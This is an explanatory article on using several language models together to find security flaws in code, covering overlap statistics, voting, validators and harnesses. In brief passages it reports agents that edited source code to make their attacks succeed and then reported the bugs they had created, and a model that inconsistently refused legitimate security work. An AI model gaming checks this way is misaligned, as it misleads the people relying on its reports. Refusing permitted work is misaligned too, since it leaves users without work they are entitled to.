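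A developer who writes as jacyjason had a GPT model and a Claude model audit the same application independently, and most of the highest-severity findings matched. This is only one informal test, but it's plausible that models agree more on an application's most serious problems than on its full list of flaws.

### What low overlap proves

When several models review the same code independently, reviewers can estimate how many flaws it contains from how many of the same flaws the models find. Biologists use this reasoning to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many fish in a second catch have marks. If few do, the lake probably holds many more fish than anyone has caught.

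Suppose each of three models has probability $r$ of finding any given flaw, and that their successes are independent. The chances that exactly one, exactly two or all three find it are:

$$P_1 = 3r(1-r)^2, \qquad P_2 = 3r^2(1-r), \qquad P_3 = r^3$$

Dividing $P_2$ by $P_1$ gives $r/(1-r)$. In Echo's data this ratio is 20/100, so $r = 1/6$. Three models with that recall would together find $1-(5/6)^3$, or about 42%, of all flaws. If 121 issues are 42% of the total, there are about 287 flaws in the three projects.

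If three models each found a random sixth of 287 flaws, the expected counts would be 99.7 flaws found by exactly one model, 19.9 by exactly two and 1.3 by all three. Echo's counts were 100, 20 and 1. Three equally capable models with no special strengths could therefore have produced nearly the same result. All three would have missed about 166 of the flaws.

The close match is only weak evidence that the calculation is right. The first two counts fit because they were used to calculate $r$ and the total. Only the third count tests the calculation, and it consists of a single shared issue. Small changes in the data would also change the estimate substantially. If two models had shared 15 issues instead of 20, with the other counts unchanged, the estimated total would be about 339 flaws. With 25 shared issues, it would be 258.

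A recall of one sixth is at least plausible. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports a recall of 13–17% for GLM-5.3 and several versions of Grok 4.6, with precision of roughly 70–90% across most of the benchmark. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools and tested different code from Echo's, so its results don't confirm the estimate. But they show that one of Echo's three models can miss most of the flaws in a codebase and still be right about most of those it reports.

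The calculation also assumes that all three models have equal recall, that all flaws are equally hard to find, and that Echo's filtering was accurate. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true, and some of the errors raise the estimate while others lower it.

- **Unequal recall makes the estimate too high.** Two models that each find 16.5% of flaws will both find about 2.7% of them. If one finds 30% and the other 3%, the average is the same, but they will both find only 0.9%. The calculation would mistake this smaller overlap for a larger number of flaws.
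- **Unequal difficulty makes it too low.** Models tend to find the same easy flaws, which raises the overlap and makes the hidden part of the codebase look smaller. Difficulty does vary a lot. In Appen's *Security Benchmark*, 21 models found an average of 87% of the passwords and keys written into code, which are close to searchable text.
- **Inaccurate filtering can distort it either way.** If 30 of the issues that only one model reported were false alarms, the estimated recall would rise to 22% and the total would fall to about 172 flaws. Treating two reports of one flaw as separate issues would also make the overlap look too small. On the other hand, if the filter discarded real flaws, the estimate leaves them out.

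Quite different assumptions can produce nearly the same counts. The table compares the first calculation with two others. In the second row, the flaws belong to three equal groups, and each model specialises in a different one, finding 60% of the flaws in that group and 10% of the rest. In the third row, the models have no specialities, and every model has a 30% chance of finding each of 90 easier flaws and a 5% chance of finding each of 450 harder ones.

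| Assumption | Total flaws | Found by one / two / three models | Missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recall, equal difficulty | 287 | 99.7 / 19.9 / 1.3 | 166 |
| Each model has a speciality | 180 | 100.4 / 20.2 / 1.1 | 58 |
| Some flaws are much harder | 540 | 100.6 / 20.2 / 2.5 | 417 |

Echo's data can't distinguish between these explanations. There could be about 60 undiscovered flaws or more than 400, and the models may have special strengths, but the data can be explained without them. The Doyensec comparison shows how badly the method can fail. For two searchers, the estimate is the product of their counts divided by the overlap. Here that is 49 × 31 / 3, or about 506 vulnerabilities in two applications, while the two products found 77 in total. One product read the code and the other did not, so there was little reason to expect much overlap, however many vulnerabilities existed.

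The estimate also leaves out any flaw that no model had a chance to find. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes harnesses that drop code before it reaches a model. One system's early stages remove 96.4% of functions. Echo used the same harness for all three models, so all three would miss a flaw in any code that the harness skipped, and that flaw wouldn't affect the overlap between their findings that the estimate relies on.

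### Whether models have special strengths

Running each model repeatedly is a better way to see which flaws it is especially good at finding. If one model finds a flaw almost every time and another almost never does, luck probably doesn't explain the difference.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview found old vulnerabilities in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Semgrep gave five other models the file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. The table counts the runs in which a model named the vulnerable function anywhere in its answer.

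| Model | OpenBSD flaw | FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Opus and Qwen had nearly opposite results, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. This is evidence that a second model can notice something that further runs of the first would keep missing. But a run counted as successful if it named the function, which is a lenient standard. In 18 of the 21 successful runs, the model presented another bug as its main finding, and no answer described either flaw completely. Two flaws are also too few to tell whether Qwen is better at a general type of problem or just happened to do well on one piece of code.

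Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis (2026), in *Large language models for vulnerability detection*, examined which types of weakness different models are good at finding. They used eleven models and gave nine of them the same 100 vulnerable Android code samples, ten for each type. Llama 2 found the fewest, 30, and Code Llama found the most, 81, but different models led on different types. GPT-4 found all ten samples with poor handling of passwords and keys, while a small model called Zephyr Beta found none. On faulty login and permission checks, Zephyr Beta found nine and GPT-4 found six.

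Some of these differences may come from the scoring. Zephyr Beta scored zero out of ten for finding the password-and-key samples, yet Kouliaridis and colleagues judged that it suggested valid improvements for eight of them. With only ten samples per type, a lead of one or two means little. The models are also several generations old, so their rankings don't show how current models would compare.

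The choice of samples and prompt mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Two newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, got a detailed prompt that listed the possible vulnerability types. Both called all 100 Android samples vulnerable, but every sample was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would also have scored perfectly. Both named the right type for 57. On another set of Android samples, usually less than one line long, they detected only 20% and 35% of the vulnerabilities.

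### Variation between runs of one model

Comparing models from different vendors requires a baseline for how much one model's findings vary between runs. Snyk (2026), another company that sells code-scanning tools, had Claude models review the same code five times with the same prompt and harness. The models reported 161 distinct findings that were not on Snyk's reference list, which came from its own scanner. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of the five repetitions and 22 appeared in all five. Findings that matched the reference list were much more stable.

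About half of the unmatched findings were therefore unique to a single run, even with the same model. Echo's figure of 83% unique to one model isn't directly comparable with this, because the code was different and Snyk did not count all its unmatched findings as real. But three runs of the same model might also have given Echo a low overlap. Mitchell's account compares the three models only with each other, so it can't show how much of the difference came from using different vendors.

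Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. According to a summary by the training site PentesterLab (2026), pooling each model's three runs substantially increased coverage for most of the models, but the extra runs also produce more findings for someone to check.

The most direct comparison between adding models from new vendors and rerunning the same model comes from AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. For *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 publicly disclosed flaws that AISLE's system had discovered in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. They gave ten small, inexpensive models the files containing each flaw and had every model review them four times. A finding counted only if it identified the right code, cause, attack condition and effect.

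Even when a model was given the right files, whether it found a flaw depended partly on chance. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw in at least one of four reviews, it missed the same flaw in at least one other. On average, four reviews by one model found 12 to 20 more flaws than a single review. Four reviews by the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws, while one review from each of the four leading models together found an average of 68.

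One review from each of four models found three more flaws than four reviews by Luna. Repeating the review accounted for much more of the improvement than mixing models did. The gain of three probably understates the value of different models in one respect, because the other three models are weaker than Luna. It may overstate that value in another, because Simecek and colleagues picked the four models after seeing all the results. Two of the four come from OpenAI, so the mixture covers only three companies.

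Cost can matter more than either effect. In the same study, twelve reviews split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while Luna's four reviews cost $128. A team with a fixed budget may therefore do best by running several cheap models many times.

Many comparisons have no such baseline. Another Snyk benchmark ran each of 180 combinations of configuration and application once. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) acknowledges that the benchmark therefore did not measure run-to-run variation, and that each difference between AI configurations is a single observation.

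### Variation between prompts and harnesses

Changing the prompt can also change which flaws a model finds. In SRLabs' study, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 22 findings on the finance application when it received its instructions in a single prompt, and 43 when the same instructions were split into several prompts. The same change raised GLM-5's count from 28 to 54 and Gemma's from 12 to 17. These are raw counts, and some of the extra findings may be false, but the increases for Claude and GLM were larger than most of the differences between models.

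SRLabs also tested how the choice of model writing the prompts affects the results. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each planned a review from a list of the application's files, data structures and web addresses, without seeing the source code. The small Qwen model then read the code and carried out each plan. Fable's narrow prompts reliably led Qwen to bugs the researchers already knew were hard to find, but they produced fewer findings overall and, in one run, a false alarm. With Opus's broader prompts, Qwen missed some of the known bugs but found serious ones it had not found with Fable's, including a way to cast votes without logging in.

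The reviewing model was the same each time, and both planners came from one vendor. SRLabs repeated its experiments only once, so some of the difference between the two sets of findings may be ordinary variation between Qwen's runs. Still, a team that can use only one reviewing model could get some of the benefit of a panel of models by giving it differently designed prompts.

A harness can easily make a model seem to specialise in certain flaws. Nohl lists three flaws as unique to Gemma, including permission checks disabled in five parts of the finance application, but Qwen also found all three after the researchers fixed the script that selected its files. In another case, Qwen missed a leak of customers' bank identifiers because the harness had assigned the relevant file to one task and the check for logging leaks to another.

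The OpenBSD flaw is a similar example from two studies. Claude Opus 4.6 missed it in all eight of Semgrep's runs on the whole file. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the same model found it in all three runs. Vidoc's harness first had the model divide a file into parts (42 for the FreeBSD file), then gave each part to a separate agent that could also open other files. GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs in this harness, but partly identified the flaw when Semgrep gave it only the vulnerable function. Someone who tested the two models in only one of these setups could reach the wrong conclusion about which was better at finding this flaw.

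Organising agents differently can also change what they find, even without changing vendors. Anthropic let 45 agents coordinate their search of 15 open-source projects through a shared forum, then compared their findings with those of agents that worked independently on assigned parts. The two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little, according to PentesterLab.

### When every model judges the same code

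Most of these differences arise when a model decides what to read and pursue. PentesterLab (2026) describes one vulnerability that leading models found only some of the time when they searched a repository freely. A local model found it every time when a simpler harness took the model through the repository file by file. Almost every model recognised the flaw once the review reached the right file.

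Results are much more similar when the models all start with the vulnerable code. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the vulnerable FreeBSD function by itself, with a short explanation of where its input comes from. All eight found the flaw, which lets data from the network overflow a fixed area of memory. Fort, the founder of AISLE, argues that the surrounding system matters more than the model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the test does not show that a cheap model could find the flaw in a large codebase after a simple request. Fort acknowledges that the models received the function directly, often with hints.

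The eight correct answers were also weaker evidence than they seemed. A reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability after the function had been fixed. Fort then ran six of the models three times each on the fixed version.

| Model | Runs that correctly called the fixed code safe |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 |
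| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 |

Models from different vendors repeatedly made the same false claim that a negative length could get past the new check. The program stores the length as an unsigned integer, which can't be negative. A panel of GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 would have agreed on this false alarm in every run.

Fort found another shared mistake with a short Java function that looks vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query. The function puts the user's input in a list but uses a different, harmless item from that list. Eight of thirteen Anthropic models wrongly called the function vulnerable, as did most of the OpenAI models and several from other companies. Several of these models lost track of which item the function had taken from the list.

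Several models can also identify the same flaw only partly. In Vidoc's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both came close to identifying a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, but neither fully identified it in three runs. The closest attempt correctly located a missing check but described it as a check on the length of some data. The actual problem was that the code accepted a kind of signature that did not suit the key.

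HoF-Bench gives a larger sample. When the models received a short briefing along with the files, all ten found the same 21 of the 95 flaws and missed the same 11. If their successes had been independent, their individual recall figures imply that all ten would have found about 0.2 flaws in common and missed about 0.03. The models' results were therefore strongly correlated, as in the studies in the previous section. The shared harness and AISLE's choice of flaws may have contributed, but much of the pattern reflects how hard the flaws were to find. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C.

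Models can therefore have low overlap in what they find in a search even if their judgement is highly correlated. For example, three hypothetical models might all recognise the same half of a codebase's flaws when they examine the right code, and never recognise the other half. On a test that gives them the relevant code, their error correlation is 1. If they search freely instead, and each independently examines the code behind one flaw in six closely enough, each finds 1/12 of all flaws, and any two have 1/72 of all flaws in common. Their error correlation, calculated with the equation from the previous section, is then only about 0.09.

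If such a codebase had 574 flaws, half of them recognisable, the expected counts would again be 99.7 flaws found by only one model, 19.9 by two and 1.3 by all three. Echo's result doesn't rule out even this extreme case. The models would miss 453 flaws. With enough further searching, any of the three could find the 166 recognisable ones, but more runs would never reveal the other 287. Simecek and colleagues suspect that the C flaws in their benchmark are hard because the evidence often lies outside the files the models received. For some of those flaws, a different configuration might help more than a fourth model.

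## Ways to combine reviewing models

When several models review the same code, a team has to combine their results into one list for developers to work through. It can keep every finding, keep only those that several models report, or have one model try to disprove what another found. Models can also work together earlier, with one commenting while another writes code, or two taking turns at the same investigation.

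### Pooling every finding

In the simplest design, each model reviews the code separately and the harness keeps every finding that any model reports. This misses only the vulnerabilities that every model misses, so no other way of selecting from the same findings can have higher recall.

Pooling findings from several models usually lowers precision. Suppose two models each report 40 findings, of which 20 are real, and they share ten of the real ones but none of the false ones. The pooled list has 30 real findings and 40 false ones, so precision falls from 50% to 43%. The same happens with any two equally precise models whose findings overlap more on real flaws than on false alarms.

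Pooling findings also produces duplicates, and matching the text won't catch them all. One model might report path traversal in the `download` handler, while another reports that the code calling it never checks file names. The reports name different functions, but one fix could resolve both. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes agents that identify such duplicates by checking whether a single fix would close several findings.

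Cloudflare's shared database held 13,841 findings, which make about 96 million pairs, so having a model compare every pair would be far too slow. Ordinary code first indexes the findings by file, function, trust boundary and rare words, and gives each one a short list of possible matches. An agent then reads only that list. Each flaw also has a key that stays the same between runs, so finding the flaw again reopens its old record. Deduplication removed 5,442 findings, or 39% of the database.

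If the agent merges reports of two separate flaws, a developer may fix one flaw and close the record for both, which hides the other. Failing to merge two reports of the same flaw only wastes someone's time.

### Voting with a threshold

Voting needs a shared list of items, such as functions, that every model judges. The harness flags an item if at least a set number of models call it vulnerable. Suppose three models each have 60% recall and wrongly flag 20% of safe items, and their errors are independent. If one vote is enough, the panel finds $1-0.4^3$, or 93.6%, of flaws and flags $1-0.8^3$, or 48.8%, of safe items. If all three must agree, it finds $0.6^3$, or 21.6%, and flags $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. For a majority, either two or three models have to flag the item, which gives these figures for recall and false alarms:

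$$3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 + 0.6^3 = 64.8\%, \qquad 3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 10.4\%$$

A majority vote therefore finds slightly more flaws than one model and raises about half as many false alarms. It improves recall only because each model finds more than half of the flaws on its own. If three independent models each had 40% recall, a majority vote would find 35.2% of the flaws.

The rules differ less when the models' answers are correlated. Suppose the three models give the same answer on a random 40% of items, as if one model had answered for all of them, and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two models is then 0.4.

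| Votes needed | Recall, independent | False alarms, independent | Recall, correlation 0.4 | False alarms, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 93.6% | 48.8% | 80.2% | 37.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 64.8% | 10.4% | 62.9% | 14.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 21.6% | 0.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |

At a correlation of 1, every rule would give the same 60% and 20% as a single model.

Correlated errors hurt unanimous voting the most, because most code is safe and even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable and the models' errors are independent, a unanimous vote flags about 11 vulnerable functions and 8 safe ones, a precision of 59%. At an error correlation of 0.4, it flags about 18 vulnerable functions and 81 safe ones, a precision of 19%. A majority vote has the same precision at that correlation but finds far more of the vulnerable functions.

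Voting works poorly for codebase search, because a model that hasn't reported a flaw may never have looked at the code that contains it. Requiring two votes would have discarded 100 of the 121 issues that Echo's panel found. A harness can get around this by asking all the models to judge each finding, but they are then judging a claim that one of them has already made.

### How voting performs on real code

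*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (Zibaeirad, 2025) tested different voting thresholds with a panel of ten open models from the CodeLlama, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. The models judged Linux kernel code from before and after a known flaw was repaired. The panel called a sample vulnerable if the share of models that did so reached the threshold, which ranged from 30% to 80%. Higher thresholds made the panel better at accepting repaired code but slightly worse at detecting flaws.

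At a threshold of 70%, the panel recognised 179 vulnerable samples. Seven of its ten members each recognised more on their own. Llama 3 8B recognised 286, but it accepted only 17 repaired samples as safe, compared with the panel's 136. The models seem to differ mostly in how readily they answer "vulnerable". Across vulnerable and repaired samples combined, each model gave between 298 and 320 correct answers, and the panel gave 315.

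In a second task, the prompt also named the known vulnerability and its type. The panel gave 292 correct answers at the 70% threshold, while its members averaged 301. Zibaeirad then switched to a 60% threshold and reports accuracy of 60–62% on this task, compared with 48–50% for the average model. On flaws that involved several files, the panel's recall was 82%, compared with an average of 64%. The gain from lowering the threshold is surprisingly large, because going from seven votes to six changes the answer only for samples with exactly six votes.

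Voting can also discard a correct minority answer. One of the kernel flaws let a malformed directory use up the processor's time. Only CodeLlama 34B and Llama 3 8B labelled the code vulnerable, and they were outvoted. However, both models also labelled the repaired version vulnerable, so they may not have recognised this flaw.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner*, tested voting among models on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. They gave five models extra training on known vulnerabilities and had each list five suspected flaws per contract. The best voting rule put the right function and vulnerability type among its top five answers for 60% of contracts, compared with 56% for the best single model. In the few cases where that model was right and the combined vote was wrong, the models mostly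 disagreed, and the other votes outweighed the correct one.

The choice of voting rule mattered more than using five models instead of one. The best rule counted votes equally and broke ties in an order learned from other data. A rule that gave better models more weight only matched the best single model on the top five answers. Its first answer was right for 9% of contracts, compared with 39% for the best single model.

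*Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (Sabir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared voting rules for four older models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama. Accepting every flag raised by any model caught 42% of the flaws (recall), but only 16% of the flags were correct (precision). Majority voting raised precision to about 51%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.36–0.37, barely above the roughly 0.35 that the better single models reached. No rule was good at finding integer overflows or writes past the end of a memory area.

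### Votes on balanced and unbalanced data

Many studies test voting on data in which half the samples are vulnerable. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on each of three views of the same C and C++ functions: the source text, a tree of its grammatical structure, and a graph of the order in which its parts can run. On a balanced test set, the source-text model had an F1 score of 73% and a majority vote of the three models had 75%. The best rule, which flagged a function if the source-text model did or if both of the others did, had 78%.

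In this last result, the rule flags everything the source-text model flags, so it can't raise fewer false alarms than that model. But if the published precision and recall describe the vulnerable functions, they imply that false alarms fell from about 29% of safe functions to 24%. The scores may instead be averages over vulnerable and safe functions, in which case the actual false-alarm rate is unknown.

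The benefit of combining models can disappear when vulnerable code is rarer. In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five code models on labelled functions and combined them by *stacking*, in which a separate small model learns how to weigh their answers. They also tried *boosting*, which trains one model several times, each time with more emphasis on the samples it got wrong, and combines the resulting versions.

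| Method | F1 on Devign (46% vulnerable) | F1 on ReVeal (10% vulnerable) |
|---|---|---|
| Single models | 59.8–61.1% | 33.6–35.2% |
| Stacking five different models | 63.2% | 32.7% |
| Boosting one model | 61.5–64.2% | 38.0–40.3% |

Stacking five different models helped on the nearly balanced data but did worse than any single model on ReVeal, the more realistic dataset. Boosting, which repeatedly trains one model on its own mistakes, helped on both. A team that uses a vendor's model as it comes usually can't do this kind of training, so the result doesn't transfer directly to most panels.

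### One model finds, another tries to disprove

A harness can pass each finding to a validator that tries to refute it, instead of having every model judge every item. The validator receives the claim and the code, then keeps or rejects the finding. It can remove false alarms but can't recover a flaw that the finder missed.

Suppose a model reports 50 real flaws and 50 false alarms, and a validator wrongly rejects five of the real flaws. If the validator keeps only 15 of the false alarms, precision rises from 50% to 75%. If it makes many of the same mistakes as the first model and keeps 40 false alarms, precision rises only to 53%.

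Cloudflare built its harness on this principle. It started as about 450 lines of instructions for a single agent session, and one run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together. About six weeks later, it could scan 128 repositories. A database saves each finding as it arrives, so a crash loses only one task instead of hours of work.

In this harness, one model searches for flaws. Three agents first map the code and the ways someone might attack it. Other agents, called hunters, each look for one class of attack and can compile and run pieces of the code in an isolated environment. Before filing a finding, a hunter must state who the attacker is and what security boundary the flaw breaks. This rule excludes empty claims, such as a claim that someone with permission to write to a database can write to it.

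Every confirmed finding needs a proof of concept, written as a test that runs on the original code. Cloudflare had seen agents edit the source code until their attack worked and then report the bug they had created. Ordinary code also checks that the files a finding cites exist, and that its test and proposed patch are valid code. Then an agent that can't file its own findings tries to disprove the remaining ones. Some real flaws are hard to trigger, so the harness sets aside certain plausible findings for a person to reproduce.

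The surviving findings go to a second system, which runs on a different model and also receives findings from another harness. It removes duplicates and checks each flaw against the latest code and the company's configuration to judge whether an attacker could reach it in production. It then prepares a fix, which passes only if the test fails before the change and succeeds afterwards. A person must review the fix before it goes into the product.

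| Point in the process | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported by the discovery harness | 20,799 |
| Left after that harness's own checks | 12,057 |
| In the second system, with the other harness's findings | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as low-risk or in the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Sent to developers | 7,245 |

These counts don't show how much the different model contributed. The largest cut came before that model reviewed anything, and the second system removed mostly duplicates. Cloudflare had earlier reported that putting two agents in deliberate disagreement works far better than telling one agent to be careful. But its validator had a different prompt and a narrower task as well as a different model, and Cloudflare did not test these changes separately.

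The share of findings rejected at the initial validation fell from 40% to 11% over time, which Cloudflare credits to better preparation of the hunters. A more lenient validator would also lower that share. Cloudflare does not give a recall figure, and repeated scans keep finding new bugs.

Microsoft uses a similar design on Windows, in a system codenamed MDASH. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes agents called auditors, which report possible flaws, and others called debaters, which argue for and against each one. If a debater can't refute a finding, MDASH treats it as more credible. Further stages merge duplicates and build inputs that trigger the flaws. MDASH uses one leading model for the hardest reasoning, smaller models for the many debates, and a second leading model as an independent check.

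MDASH found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in an unpublished test driver, with no false positives. On old versions of two Windows components, it found 96% of 28 known flaws in one and all seven in the other. These are strong results on difficult code, but they measure the whole system, including tools that Microsoft built for specific components. Microsoft argues that a single model tends to miss flaws when the evidence is spread across several files, and that splitting the work into stages reveals them. It doesn't report running the same stages with only one model, so we can't tell how much the stages helped and how much using different models did.

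The models in such a harness don't all need to be large. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, a specialised model of that name can handle up to 90% of MDASH's tasks, leaving the exceptionally hard tasks to the largest models. Microsoft reports comparable performance at half the cost of leading models.

### What a second model can catch

A validator from another vendor catches some kinds of false alarm better than others. Since mid-2025, SonicWall, a network security company, has used models from several vendors in turn to check findings in a large body of C code. Madugula reports in *Finding Vulnerabilities at Scale* that cross-checking helped catch invented details, such as a function that doesn't exist or a path the program can't take. A model from another family is unlikely to invent the same detail. But cross-checking didn't remove biases that the models share, such as a tendency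 to flag familiar risky functions without looking at how the program uses them.

Madugula illustrates this with a constructed example. A function converts special characters for display on a web page, which can make the text up to seven times longer, and copies the result into memory without checking that it fits. Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1 all flag this as a buffer overflow, meaning that data can run past the end of its allotted memory. An agent with access to the whole codebase then finds all 11 places that call the function. Each one reserves memory nine times the length of the input, so the text always fits.

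The three models agreed because none of them had the calling code. As with missed flaws, more context would probably have helped more than adding another vendor's model.

Madugula's distinction seems sound, but SonicWall ran no controlled experiments to measure it. Catching invented details doesn't always require a second model, because Cloudflare's ordinary code can check whether a cited file exists. Models from different families can also produce the same invented detail. In Fort's test on the repaired FreeBSD function, several produced the same false claim about a negative length.

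Filters like SonicWall's also discard some real flaws. Madugula argues that a false alarm in a developer's queue does more harm than a real finding lost at an early stage. That may be reasonable for minor bugs in a queue that developers would otherwise ignore, but it's much harder to defend for a flaw that lets a stranger take over a firewall.

### A debate or a test

Sabir and colleagues mainly tested how well groups of models write secure code. They compared ten pipelines on two sets of programming tasks. Several pipelines used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known patterns of flaws, and others relied only on models' judgements. The table gives the share of programs that counted as secure.

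| Pipeline | SecLLMEval (112 tasks) | SecLLMHolmes (106 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One model writes the code | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| 2. Several models write it and CodeQL filters the results | 79.5% | 98.1% |
| 3. One model writes it and GPT-4o repairs what CodeQL flags | 77.7–82.1% | 86.8–94.3% |
| 4. As 2, with a repair of the best candidate if none passes | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| 5. As 4, with several models attempting the repair | 95.5% | 94.3% |
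| 6. One model finds and repairs flaws, without CodeQL | 61.4% | 77.4% |
| 7. Models check one another's code | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| 8. Models vote on whether code is vulnerable | 57.1% | 79.3% |
| 9. Models debate the code | 68.8% | 78.3% |
| 10. Pipelines 5 and 7 combined | 97.3% | 99.1% |

Pipelines that used CodeQL did far better than those in which models only checked, voted or debated. Some of this advantage comes from the grading method, because code counted as secure if CodeQL found no flaw, and these pipelines had already used CodeQL to repair or select their code. In a smaller test, another scanner, Bandit, passed all 74 Python programs, while CodeQL still found problems in one or two.

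The fairer comparison is between the pipelines that never used CodeQL. On SecLLMEval, having models check one another's code and having them debate it each scored more than ten points higher than a majority vote. On SecLLMHolmes, none of these methods differed much from having one model write the code with no review. Exchanging arguments may therefore help more than counting votes on some kinds of tasks, but not all.

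### A second opinion during coding

A reviewing model can also comment before the code is finished. GitHub introduced a reviewer called Rubber Duck in its Copilot command-line tool to do this. When a Claude model is writing the code, a GPT model receives its plan, code or tests and returns a short list of concerns. The coding model then decides what to change. It can trigger a review after drafting a plan, after writing complex code, or after writing tests but before running them. A developer can also request one at any time. In May 2026, GitHub added the reverse, in which Claude reviews the work of GPT models.

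An early review can prevent a mistake from spreading into later work. In one of GitHub's examples, new code stopped saving a piece of data that three other files still tried to read. In another, a planned scheduler would have exited immediately after starting, without running any jobs.

GitHub tested the idea on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement could still be small. If Sonnet solved 40% of problems and Opus 45%, for example, closing 74.7% of the gap would mean solving about 44%. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the reviewer raised Sonnet's score by 3.8%.

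The benchmark measures whether code solves a programming problem, not whether it is secure. The `download` handler would pass any test that requests only ordinary reports. The comparison also doesn't show that the reviewer must come from another vendor, since a second Claude session might have helped too. In Song's tests, two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many planted errors as one GPT-5.4 review plus one Claude review.

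This design depends heavily on the model that writes the code, because that model often decides when to request a review and how to respond to it. It may not request one for a change that it misclassifies as simple. A required security review before the code enters the main codebase would still catch some of those cases.

### Taking turns in one conversation

XBOW, which sells a system that attacks web applications to find their weaknesses, tried combining models more closely in 2025. Its agents work in a loop in which the model chooses an action, such as running a command, receives the result and chooses the next action. XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys* describes agents that pick one of two models at random for each step. Both models continue the same conversation, and each treats the other's messages as its own.

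The agents received a vulnerability's type and rough location and had at most 80 steps to exploit it. XBOW compared pairs of agents and counted a pair as successful if either agent solved the challenge.

| Pair of agents | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro twice | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 twice | 57.5% |
| One Sonnet agent and one Gemini agent | 57.2% |
| Two agents that each mix Sonnet and Gemini | 68.8% |

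Running the two models separately did no better than running Sonnet twice, but mixing them within each agent solved 11 percentage points more of the challenges. XBOW's explanation is that a hard challenge takes several good ideas, and one model may be better at coming up with some of them and the other with the rest.

To see how this could work, suppose a challenge requires two ideas. In one session, model A has a 90% chance of finding the first and a 20% chance of finding the second, and model B's chances are reversed. Either model alone solves the challenge 18% of the time, and at least one of two separate agents solves it 33% of the time. If the models instead take turns in a shared session, and each model's chances are halved because it gets half the turns, together they find each idea 50.5% of the time and both ideas 25.5% of the time. At least one of two such mixed agents then solves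 the challenge about 45% of the time.

Mixing two Claude models gave only the average of their separate results, apparently because they were too similar. The gain was largest for Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which differed most in which challenges were hard for them. A much weaker partner could make the mixed agent worse than the stronger model alone. Mixing can also cost more, because vendors charge less for text their model has recently processed, and both models must process the whole conversation.

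These models are now old, and exploiting a vulnerability differs from finding one in source code. XBOW's agents could detect when they had succeeded, which a model reading code often can't do. The design may still suit searches in which a model follows many leads and abandons most of them.

Mixed agents are much less suited to validating flaws than to searching for them. Each model treats the other's messages as its own, and *Self-Attribution Bias* found that models judge insecure changes more leniently when the changes appear as their own earlier messages. It would be better to check the results of a search in a new session.

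### When a model refuses or becomes unavailable

Even a model that adds few new findings can be useful as a replacement when another model refuses a task. In Cloudflare's tests, Mythos Preview was inconsistent in refusing legitimate security work. It declined to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. In another case, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration attack. Publicly available models have extra safeguards that this version lacked, so they may refuse more of this work.

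If the harness records a refusal as a review with no findings, the effect is the same as a miss. A harness that recognises refusals can send the task to another vendor's model instead. Technical failures can also be recorded as reviews with no findings. Cloudflare found that error messages sometimes arrived as ordinary text in a successful response, so its harness logged the task as complete. Cloudflare now checks the text of responses and repeats any hunt that ends with no findings.

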